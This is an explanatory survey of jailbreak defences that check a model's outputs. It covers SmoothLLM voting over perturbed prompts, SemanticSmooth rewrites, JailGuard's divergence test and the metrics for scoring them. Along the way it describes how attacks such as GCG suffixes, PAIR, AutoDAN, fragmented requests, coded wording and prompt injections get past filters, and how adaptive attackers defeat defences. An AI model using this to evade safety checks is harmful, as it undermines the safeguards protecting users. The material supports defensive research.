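# Checking a model's answers for jailbreaks: comparing responses to altered prompts and detecting harm in the output

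## What an output check is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. A chat model is a language model trained further to treat the text as a request from a user. An output check is a test that uses the chat model's responses to decide whether an answer should be shown to the user. Developers add such checks because training alone does not reliably keep a model from producing harmful material.

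The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes that training in two stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the model learns a great deal of what is on the internet, including things nobody wants it to repeat. Post-training then shapes how it responds, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those rated well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse, by rewarding it for declining requests for, say, weapon instructions. The model learns a tendency to refuse prompts like the ones in its training, rather than a list of forbidden subjects, so it can fail to refuse a prompt that looks different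 enough.

A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits this gap and gets a model to produce content that its training taught it to refuse. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) built a harmless version of this problem in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple", and trained three small open models to avoid the word. When asked what colour red and blue make, one trained model replied that the mixture gives a colour between the two. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. The researchers then used a program to search for strings of characters that would make the model begin its answer with "Purple" when added to the end of a question. These strings were unlike anything in the training data, and when they were added to the same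 questions, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

Character strings found by search are one broad kind of attack. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also lists hand-written scenarios, prompts written by another language model, requests disguised by a code or a little-used language, and conversations that build up to the harmful request over several turns.

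### From prompt to released answer

A prompt may first go through an input filter, which examines only the prompt and can refuse it immediately. If the prompt passes, the target model, which is the model the developer wants to protect, generates an answer. The output check then releases the answer, replaces it with a stock refusal, or, in some designs, sends it to a second model for rewriting. A streaming check runs while the answer is still being generated and can cut it off midway.

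Wang and colleagues put the attacker's task in one line. With R for the response and G for the attacker's harmful goal, a jailbreak gets past an output check only when

Assess(R) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

that is, when the check lets the response through and the response really does serve the harmful goal. So the attacker has to overcome the target model's own refusals and the check with the same prompt.

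An output check has more information than an input filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, observe that output filters may be easier to design because they can receive both the prompt and the answer. An input filter has to predict what the target model will do with a prompt. In the purple experiment, it would have to recognise an unlimited number of strings that might work, whereas an output check need only search the answer for one word. Kim and colleagues broke the input defences they tried with attacks tailored to them, but they did not break the word search.

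*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how people testing an earlier defence at the AI company Anthropic got past its input filter by scattering pieces of a request through a longer, innocent text. These attacks often became detectable once the target model began to respond, because the response put the pieces back together. The testers also found ways to get answers in coded wording that looks innocent unless one can see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an exchange classifier, a harm detector that examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

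An output check does not always stop more attacks than an input filter, even though it has more information. Wang and colleagues tested several guard models (separate language models trained to detect harm) as input filters and as output checks for a small Llama 3 model, against nine kinds of attack. With WildGuard, an average of 14.3% of attacks succeeded when it filtered inputs and 15.8% when it checked outputs. With GuardReasoner, the averages were 13.5% and 14.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a check like GuardReasoner partly duplicates the target model's own refusals, so it adds less than its accuracy would imply.

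A third kind of test examines the target model's internal signals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes the trade-offs among the three. Tests on prompts take little compute, but rewording a prompt can hide its intent. Tests on internal signals draw on richer information, but outsiders seldom have access to those signals in a commercial model. Outputs are often all that an outside party can observe, but tests on them can miss harm that a response expresses only implicitly.

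Consistency checks are harder to classify in this scheme. A consistency check sends several variants (altered copies) of the user's prompt to the target model and compares the answers. The best-known early example is SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which changes characters at random. Kim and colleagues list it among the defences that process inputs, since it alters the prompt. Wang and colleagues place it at the output stage, which seems the better classification because the verdict depends on how the target model answers the variants.

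### Counting the errors

The figure that papers on jailbreaks quote most is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that still obtain a harmful answer. Robey and colleagues define it with a function JB that takes the value 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. For n attack prompts with responses R₁ to Rₙ,

attack success rate = (JB(R₁) + … + JB(Rₙ)) / n.

The score then depends on JB, which may be a search for a telltale phrase, a trained classifier, a language model with a scoring guide, or a person. Human judges do not always agree either. For the work on judges in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 200 prompt-response pairs and agreed on about 95% of them. A gap of two or three percentage points between two defences is therefore hard to trust unless the same judge scored both using the same threshold. Wang and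 colleagues set a high threshold, counting an attack as successful only if the judging model, GPT-4o, gave the response the top score of 5.

Two other rates describe the check itself. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Many papers give the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Most checks produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which the check flags an answer.

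In an invented example, a harm detector gives each of 200 answers, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the harmful answers and 8 of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 8%. The other two rows show the same detector and answers at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, released | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, released |
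|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 8 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 99 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks seven more harmful answers and seventeen more harmless ones. Raising it to 0.8 lets through nearly all the harmless answers, but also thirty harmful ones. The right threshold depends on the application. An operator worried about weapons might accept the one in the top row, but a homework helper that used it would lose its users. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in this table, so false positives matter more in practice than they do here.

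The detection rate and the attack success rate are easy to confuse. Suppose the 100 harmful answers came from 400 attack prompts, and the target model refused the other 300. Without a check, the attack success rate is 100 in 400, or 25%. With the threshold at 0.5, the check misses ten harmful answers and the rate falls to 2.5%. If a less resistant target model had produced the same 100 harmful answers from only 125 prompts, the attack success rate would be 80% without the check and 8% with it. The check's detection rate is 90% in both cases, but with the check in place, the second system's attack success rate is more than three times as high.

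Published results can mislead in this way. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 23.7% of attacks on the Llama 3 model succeeded without a guard model. Adding the guard model Llama Guard lowered that to 22.7% when it worked as an input filter and 22.5% when it worked as an output check, which is hardly any protection in either place. Yet 70.4% of attack attempts passed Llama Guard as an input filter and only 22.5% passed it as an output check, which makes checking outputs look much more effective. Llama 3 had refused most of the attacks on its own, and those refusals count in the output check's favour because they contain nothing harmful for it to miss.

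To compare detectors fairly, researchers usually hold the false positive rate fixed. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) set every detector to flag 1% of harmless cases and compared how many jailbreaks each one missed. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, missed 13.1%, while a detector that the researchers kept retraining on its own labels missed 0.2%. Both detectors examine only prompts, but the same method works for outputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector's misses rose only to 0.3%, because it separates harmful from harmless cases well. The invented detector in the table above separates them less well, so its misses rise much more as its false positive rate falls.

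A threshold tuned to flag a certain share of cases may flag a different share on new data. Cunningham and colleagues tuned theirs so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), which detects attacks from a model's internal signals, used the threshold with the fewest misses among those that flagged no more than 0.1% of harmless cases in its tuning data. On fresh text, one version of the detector flagged 0.5%, five times the limit. The paper presents the limit as a rule for choosing the threshold, not a guarantee, because the rate may change when the mix of cases does.

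### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about what an output check should look for, and some doubt that any such check can suffice. Robey and colleagues build on the finding that most attack strings stop working when a few characters are changed, so the answers to altered copies of a prompt will expose an attack. Cunningham and colleagues rely on a separate detector that examines the exchange for harm. Piet and colleagues also favor keeping the detector separate, because a developer can retrain a small classifier far more often than a frontier model.

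Others propose having the target model assess its own answer, arguing that a model able to write the answer can also recognise what is wrong with it. A survey of prompt security, also titled *SoK* (2025), describes several ways to do this, including having the model criticise a draft or reconstruct the likely prompt from the response. Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there can be models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, and so reject the premise that all these designs share.

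Experiments can settle much of this disagreement. Voting over altered prompts works only if the alterations disrupt jailbreaks more than ordinary questions. A detector that reads the answer works only if the harm is visible there. It is visible when the forbidden output is the word "purple", but may not be when the output is a chemical procedure written as a riddle. Any check will block some harmless answers, and the designs may differ widely in how many. They also differ in computation and delay, because a consistency check has the target model answer the same question several times, while a small classifier adds little to the computation needed for one answer.

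It also matters whether a check holds up against people who know about it and keep trying. Kim and colleagues retrained their three models against the strings that had broken them, and the retrained models resisted every new string made in the old way. They then repeated the search against the retrained models and found strings with which the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time.

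## The case for voting over altered copies of a prompt

Typing errors disrupt attack strings more than ordinary language. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a program that searches for attack strings and adds them to harmful requests as suffixes. A suffix usually looks like gibberish and depends on its exact characters, but a few wrong letters seldom destroy the meaning of a plain request. So if a defender changes some characters at random, the suffix should stop working while the request stays understandable, and a model with safety training will then refuse it.

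Robey and colleagues built SmoothLLM on this difference. They took GCG suffixes that had attack success rates of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open chat models from 2023, and changed between 5% and 20% of the characters. The success rate at least halved at nearly every level of change. At 10%, it fell below 1% for some kinds of change, which are insertions and patches according to the text but swaps according to the caption of the chart showing these results. According to an appendix, the chart comes from runs of the whole defence with two to ten copies, so it does not isolate the effect of altering a single copy.

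### How the vote works

SmoothLLM borrows from randomized smoothing, which protects image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common label. It has three settings: the number of copies N, the percentage q of characters to change, and a margin γ, normally one half. It handles each prompt as follows.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter each at random. An insertion adds a random character after q% of the characters. A swap replaces q% of the characters, at scattered positions, with random ones. A patch replaces one unbroken stretch of the same total length.
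2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Score each answer 1 (a jailbreak) or 0 with the judge function JB.
4. Take the vote. If the share of answers that scored 1 is greater than γ, the verdict is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so a tie counts as safe.
5. Choose at random one of the answers whose score matches the verdict, and show it to the user.

The changes fall on the whole prompt, because the defender does not know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix starts.

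The choice of judge explains why step 5 releases a harmful answer whenever most of the copies produced one. In the GCG tests, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any answer containing none of them scored 1. Helpful answers to a harmless question therefore also score 1, so the verdict is 1 and the user gets an answer. With this judge, the vote measures whether the target model refuses most of the copies.

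An operator with a judge that reliably recognised harm could check the answer to the original prompt and skip the vote. Voting makes most sense where refusals are easier to recognise than harm. Even then, a judge that detects refusals by matching a list of phrases can make mistakes. With 20% of the characters changed, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a jumble of unrelated words, and the judge scored this as a jailbreak because it contained no phrase on the list. As a result, heavier noise raised the measured attack success rate when there were few copies. JailGuard, a later consistency check, compares the answers with one another instead of judging each one.

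### When more copies help

To choose N and q, Robey and colleagues made a simplifying assumption about suffixes. Write the prompt as [G; S], a goal G followed by a suffix S that jailbreaks the model. The suffix is k-unstable if, for every string S′ of the same length,

JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 if and only if d(S, S′) ≥ k,

where d is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. If k is 5, four changed characters never break the attack and five always do.

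Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent, so counting the ones that defeat it is like counting heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack:

defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up.

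| Copies | Defence success if α = 0.8 | Defence success if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 36.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% |

At α = 0.8, going from 5 copies to 11 raises the vote's success rate from 94.2% to 98.8%. At α = 0.4, the same step lowers it from 31.7% to 24.7%, because the jailbreak is now expected to succeed on most copies and a larger vote is more likely to reflect that. Even numbers of copies do better than the odd numbers next to them because ties count as safe. With two copies, for example, one failed jailbreak is enough to stop the attack.

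Under k-instability, α depends on how many of the changes land in the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and swaps hit M of the m positions. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the old character. (The paper prints C(M, i) as the first factor, apparently a slip, since the i positions come from the s characters of the suffix.)

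The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, with 96 in the suffix. At q = 5%, eight characters change. The formula gives an α of 0.99 if k is 2 and 0.51 if k is 5, but only 0.01 if k is 8, since all eight changes would have to land in the suffix. Doubling q to 10% raises α for k = 8 to 0.79. An operator facing an attack that takes more changes to break therefore has to change more characters before adding copies, and those extra changes damage ordinary questions.

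### Results on the models of 2023

With swaps and more than six copies, the attack success rate of GCG fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. The rates for RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, two other programs that produce suffixes, fell to nearly zero. These figures show the defence at its best, because Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and plotted the most effective combination.

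They also reported what one extra query buys. The table gives GCG's success rates with q = 10% and two copies, in per cent.

| Target model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

Patches do worst, presumably because a single unbroken stretch can miss the suffix altogether.

PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies, produces readable prompts with no fragile string in them. With ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable, left PAIR's success at 81%, 43% and 15% on the same three models. Against GCG, both defenses held the attack's success to 1% or less on every model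 in that comparison. SmoothLLM's advantage over a simple input filter therefore came from PAIR, the attack to which the argument about fragile strings applies least. Robey and colleagues' abstract first claimed the state of the art, but the 2025 journal version claimed only "improved robustness".

The defence also made models less accurate on harmless questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and 70.3% with it, using patches, q = 5% and 20 copies. Vicuna fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps protect better than patches but reduce accuracy more. With swaps, Llama 2 scored 64.3% with 20 copies and 55.1% with two, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy falls because step 5 always gives the user an answer to a garbled prompt.

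Robey and colleagues tried to fix this by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the verdict was 0. They also raised γ to (N − 1)/N, so that the verdict is 1 only if every copy scores 1. They report that this variant matched the undefended model's scores on an instruction-following test, and that GCG succeeded at most 2% of the time and PAIR about as often as against ordinary SmoothLLM. The rule as printed cannot have produced those results. Altering the prompt breaks a fragile attack in most copies, so the verdict is 0 and the rule returns the answer to the intact attack. The version they tested presumably withheld the original answer in such cases.

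### A test against an informed attacker

GCG picks its characters using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. SmoothLLM's random sampling and voting have no gradient, so GCG cannot run against it directly. Robey and colleagues built a stand-in that has gradients and alters tokens instead of characters. They ran GCG on the stand-in and tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM with ten copies. These suffixes did no better than ones made for an undefended model.

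That is weak evidence of resistance, since the attack had been optimised for a different system. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that randomness can make successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them, so a failed search can make a defence look stronger than it is. The test also left out attacks that need no gradients, such as PAIR. PAIR needs only the model's replies, so an attacker can run it against SmoothLLM as easily as against an undefended model.

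### Changing the wording instead of the characters

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the vote but replaced the character noise with rewrites that keep most of the meaning. The team included all four researchers who developed SmoothLLM. In their defence, SemanticSmooth, the target model rewrites each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing, or reformatting the text with headings and lists.

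Different rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling mangles a gibberish suffix but leaves a fluent PAIR prompt intact. PAIR often wraps its request in a fictional scene, and a summary tends to drop the scene and expose the request. Summaries also drop details that matter in harmless prompts. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the policy, to read each prompt and assign a probability to each rewrite. Training maximises

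E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))],

where E is an average, x′ is an attack, x is a harmless prompt, T is a rewrite drawn from the policy and F is the target model. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers the attack and −1 if it refuses. CORRECT is 1 for a right answer to the harmless prompt and −1 for a wrong one. The reward depends on one rewritten copy rather than a full vote, which makes training cheaper.

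The next table shows results on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN is a program that evolves hand-written jailbreaks. The last two columns show, for harmless prompts, the share of instructions the model followed and how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to an older model's. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
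|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Summaries only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Rewrites chosen evenly | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Rewrites chosen by policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Rewording alone explains only part of the gain. When the seven rewrites are equally likely, PAIR succeeds about as often as it does against SmoothLLM. The improvement comes with the policy for choosing among them, which favours summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. In effect, the policy has learned to detect suspicious prompts and alter them more heavily. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG, PAIR and instruction-following prompts, so the AutoDAN and preference columns better show how it handles unfamiliar prompts, and it performs well in both. It did less well on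 Llama 2, where the share of instructions followed fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could adjust to the defence. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time against the policy version of SemanticSmooth, 48% against SmoothLLM with swaps, and 76% with no defence. The figures for AutoDAN were 42%, 56% and 90%. SemanticSmooth still did best, but each attack succeeded at least a third of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends heavily on how well the target model rewrites prompts.

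Ji and colleagues found that some GCG suffixes, though they look like gibberish, carry a meaning that the model picks up and a paraphrase can preserve. When Vicuna paraphrased prompts containing GCG suffixes, the suffix often became a readable instruction about, say, tone or output format. The researchers showed people two such paraphrases and the model's response to one of the original prompts, then asked which prompt had produced it. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, paraphrasing alone cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 12%.

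### Attempts to put the guarantee on firmer ground

SmoothLLM's formula holds only for k-unstable suffixes, a condition that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that alter or inspect prompts, restates explicitly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks meet it. They changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR prompts for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell steeply and then levelled off above zero, where k-instability predicts a sudden drop to nothing. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the curve

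attack success after i changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013

fitted the measurements well, and it never goes below 1.3%. PAIR declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak survives k or more changes with probability at most ε. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the suffix),

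and the voting formula stays as it was. In their example, an operator accepts ε = 0.05, reads off the curve that k must be 6, and uses ten copies to be at least 95% sure of stopping the attack. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100 and q = 10%, the bound puts α at about 0.93, and three copies would already give 98.6%.

That calculation assumes the residual risk is spread evenly over all suffixes. The curve averages over hundreds of prompts, and a 5% average may mean that each suffix survives 5% of the time or that one suffix in twenty nearly always survives. In the second case, extra copies don't help against the suffix that nearly always survives, because its α is close to zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that the fitted constants may not carry over to other models and attacks, and they assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

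Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, changed the defence instead. Their version hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens from the model in each copy, and they fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests with such gaps. If an attacker has altered r of n tokens and each copy keeps j of the n, a copy contains none of the altered tokens with probability

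ρ = C(n − r, j) / C(n, j).

Those copies are the same as copies of the original prompt, so the attacker cannot influence them. If there are enough of them, the attacker cannot change the majority vote, however clever the alterations are.

The idea is sound, but the published guarantee is overstated. Cheng and colleagues state that the winning verdict must lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but their own proof gives 2 − 2ρ. This matters at the setting they recommend, which keeps 70% of the tokens. A single altered token is then visible in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case it determines the verdict in all of those copies, so no majority is safe. The proof can protect a prompt only if the altered tokens are hidden in more than half of the copies, and they found that the model's accuracy on general questions falls when that much of the text is hidden.

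Chen and colleagues also did not assume that attacks are fragile. They considered a detector that scores many randomly altered copies of a harmful prompt, and calculated how low its average score could fall if an attacker changed a given number of characters in the most damaging way. With character noise like SmoothLLM's and a million random copies per prompt, they could guarantee detection against an average of 2.25 to 3.84 changed characters anywhere in the prompt, depending on the model used as the detector. In a separate set-up for suffix attacks, the average was 5.26. These figures depend on a very low detection threshold, an average score of 0.000046. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the guarantees for two related kinds of noise fell to zero.

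Their guarantee covers a detector that reads prompts. They describe how the same mathematics could apply to the target model's answers, but expect useful guarantees to remain difficult in that setting. Part of the limit comes from language itself. They estimate that changing about five well-chosen characters is enough to remove the harmful meaning from a typical request in their test set, and no detector should keep flagging a request that has become harmless. By comparison, the suffixes that Robey and colleagues collected for Llama 2 averaged 96 characters.

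## The case for measuring how far the answers diverge

Voting over altered copies of a prompt requires a judge to classify each answer. In SmoothLLM's main tests, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, but some attacks produce answers that contain nothing for such a list to match. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen messages for spam, and a fraudster ends a message with an instruction to assess some other text. The model replies "Not spam" and the fraudulent message gets through, but the reply is neither a refusal nor harmful in itself.

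Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed JailGuard, a consistency check, to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images. They call prompt injections "hijacking attacks". JailGuard compares the model's answers to several variants of an input and flags the input if the answers differ too much. Because it measures only this difference, it needs no list of harmful subjects. The first version of *JailGuard* appeared in December 2023 and the journal version in 2025.

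SmoothLLM relies on the assumption that attacks are fragile, and Zhang and colleagues extend that assumption from strings found by search to elaborate templates.

### From eight answers to one number

JailGuard handles each input as follows.

1. Make N variants, normally eight, and have the target model answer each one.
2. Turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. JailGuard looks up a ready-made vector for every word and takes the average.
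3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, S(i, j) = Vᵢ · Vⱼ / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The results fill a table with N rows and N columns.
4. Divide each row by its sum, so that its entries add up to 1. Row i, now written Qᵢ, has the form of a probability distribution and shows how closely answer i resembles each of the N answers.
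5. Compare every pair of rows using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another: D(i, j) = Σ Qᵢ(k) · ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)), summed over k from 1 to N. It is 0 when the rows are identical.
6. Flag the input if any D(i, j) reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5 and 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts pictures.

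If the model refuses all eight versions of a prompt, the answers resemble one another, so their divergence is low and the attack would go undetected. JailGuard therefore uses the list of refusal phrases for this one case, flagging any input for which every answer contains such a phrase.

The table illustrates the arithmetic with three answers. In the first line, two answers comply with a request and have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while the third refuses and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them.

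| Answers | Row 1, rescaled | Row 3, rescaled | Divergence of row 1 from row 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two comply, one refuses | 0.444, 0.422, 0.133 | 0.188, 0.188, 0.625 | 0.52 | flagged |
| All agree (0.95) | 0.345, 0.328, 0.328 | 0.328, 0.328, 0.345 | 0.001 | released |
| Harmless but varied (0.7) | 0.417, 0.292, 0.292 | 0.292, 0.292, 0.417 | 0.045 | flagged |

The last line is a false alarm. Any request without a single right answer can cause one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking a model to suggest names for a friendly chat group.

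The threshold makes sense only for a given number of variants. If all N answers have the same similarity s to one another, the divergence between any two rows is

(1 − s) · ln(1/s) / (1 + (N − 1) · s).

With s = 0.7 this gives 0.045 for three answers but 0.018 for eight, which is just under the threshold. The measure is more sensitive to one outlier than to a general spread. If seven of the eight answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and the eighth has 0.7 to each of them, the largest divergence is 0.027 and JailGuard flags the input, even though these answers agree more on average than the eight with s = 0.7, which it let through.

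In the paper's examples, three attacks produced divergences of 1.12, 0.22 and 0.05. A harmless request for code to imitate a "fake chatbot" produced divergences between 0.002 and 0.013, although some of the other defences blocked it. Averaged word vectors are crude because they ignore word order, but using better vectors made little difference. On 1,000 text items, average accuracy was 81.7% with the standard vectors, 81.9% with a larger set and 80.2% with vectors from BERT, a language model that takes context into account.

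### One different answer is enough

SmoothLLM stops an attack only if at least half of the copies defeat it. JailGuard needs a single copy to do so. If α is again the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack, JailGuard catches a jailbreak with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ,

provided that a refusal differs enough from a harmful answer to reach the threshold. For α = 0.4 and eight copies, that is 98%, compared with 41% for the majority vote.

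The same arithmetic increases false alarms on harmless prompts. If each variant of a harmless prompt has a 2% chance of drawing an odd answer, eight variants raise a false alarm 15% of the time and 32 variants 48% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed the number of variants on a sample of 1,000 text items. Going from 2 variants to 32 raised the detection rate of their best version from 66% to 100%, but for most versions accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell. For example, the target model usually gave one plain sentence when asked whether Antarctica lies at the North or South Pole. With more variants, the answers sometimes included a roundabout one with the same content, which raised the divergence to 0.11.

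Zhang and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy when the number of variants is cut from eight to four, and they recommend four to six when computing power is limited.

A jailbreak goes undetected if it survives every alteration, because eight similar harmful answers diverge little. *Breaking the Assumptions* describes attacks whose payload is the meaning of the request, so an edit that preserves the meaning does not stop them.

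An injection can also escape detection if altering it usually makes it fail. When an altered injection fails, the model does its proper task instead of refusing. If all eight variants fail, the answers agree, none contains a refusal phrase, and JailGuard passes the input. The system then processes the original, with the injection intact. For α = 0.95, all eight variants would fail about two times in three. Comparing the variants' answers with the answer to the unaltered input would detect these injections, but would require one more query.

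### Eighteen ways to alter an input

The method depends heavily on the alterations, which must break attacks without changing the meaning of a harmless question. Zhang and colleagues call their alteration procedures mutators, and wrote eight for text and ten for images.

Four of the text mutators change characters. One replaces characters at random, one inserts them, one deletes them, and one inserts punctuation marks. The first two use a six-character placeholder, and each character has a 0.5% chance of triggering a change, whereas SmoothLLM altered 5% to 20% of the characters. A fifth mutator replaces words with synonyms, and a sixth translates the whole prompt into a randomly chosen language and back.

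The other two are targeted versions of replacement and insertion. They count how often each word occurs in the prompt, score each sentence by adding up the counts of its words, and pick the three highest-scoring sentences. Characters in those sentences are five times as likely to trigger a change. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that role-playing jailbreaks are repetitive, which harmless prompts seldom are. In one template, the name of an invented character occurs 19 times. The score is a plain sum, though, so a sentence can also rank high just because it is long.

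Four of the ten image mutators change the geometry (two flips, a rotation, and cropping with resizing), and one covers a random spot with a small black square. The other five change pixel values by inverting bright pixels, removing colour, blurring, shifting brightness and hue, or reducing the number of colour levels.

No single mutator works best on everything. Synonym replacement did better than any other mutator on the simplest injections, but worse than most on jailbreak templates. The default version of JailGuard therefore draws a mutator at random for each variant. An optimisation program set the choice of mutators and their probabilities using earlier test results. The text mutators are targeted insertion (0.52), punctuation (0.24) and translation (0.24). The image mutators are blurring (0.45), rotation (0.34) and reducing the number of colour levels (0.21).

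### Results on text

Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,000 items covering 15 types of attack. The text part has 2,000 jailbreaks of seven types, 2,000 injections of five types and 6,000 harmless prompts from public collections of instructions. They kept only attacks that worked on GPT-3.5. For the jailbreaks, a model had to give the response the top score of 5 before two of the researchers checked it by hand.

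The table gives results, as percentages, for the whole text set. The share of harmless prompts flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Check | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, mixed mutators | 86.1 | 13.8 | 86.1 |
| JailGuard, targeted insertion | 79.2 | 11.6 | 84.7 |
| JailGuard, random insertion | 70.2 | 11.3 | 81.3 |
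| JailGuard, punctuation | 65.7 | 8.1 | 81.4 |
| JailGuard, translation | 83.4 | 20.7 | 80.9 |
| JailGuard, synonyms | 79.3 | 27.5 | 75.2 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 45.0 | 6.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-3.5 asked to spot attacks | 87.8 | 37.6 | 72.6 |
| Combined content detector | 49.5 | 32.3 | 60.4 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because harmless prompts make up 60% of the set. A check that released everything would score 60%, about the same as the content detector. JailGuard flagged nearly twice as many attacks as SmoothLLM but also more than twice as many harmless prompts, and nobody adjusted the two to the same false positive rate. A false positive rate of 13.8% is high even in this set and would be a bigger problem in real traffic.

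The comparison also puts SmoothLLM at a disadvantage because half of the attacks are injections, which rarely end in a refusal when they fail. Still, mixing parts of the two defences shows that JailGuard detects more attacks because of its divergence test and raises fewer false alarms because its alterations are lighter. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's variants but replaced the divergence test with SmoothLLM's vote over refusal phrases, the detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. When they applied the divergence test to SmoothLLM's alterations, it caught 83% to 87% of attacks but also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts.

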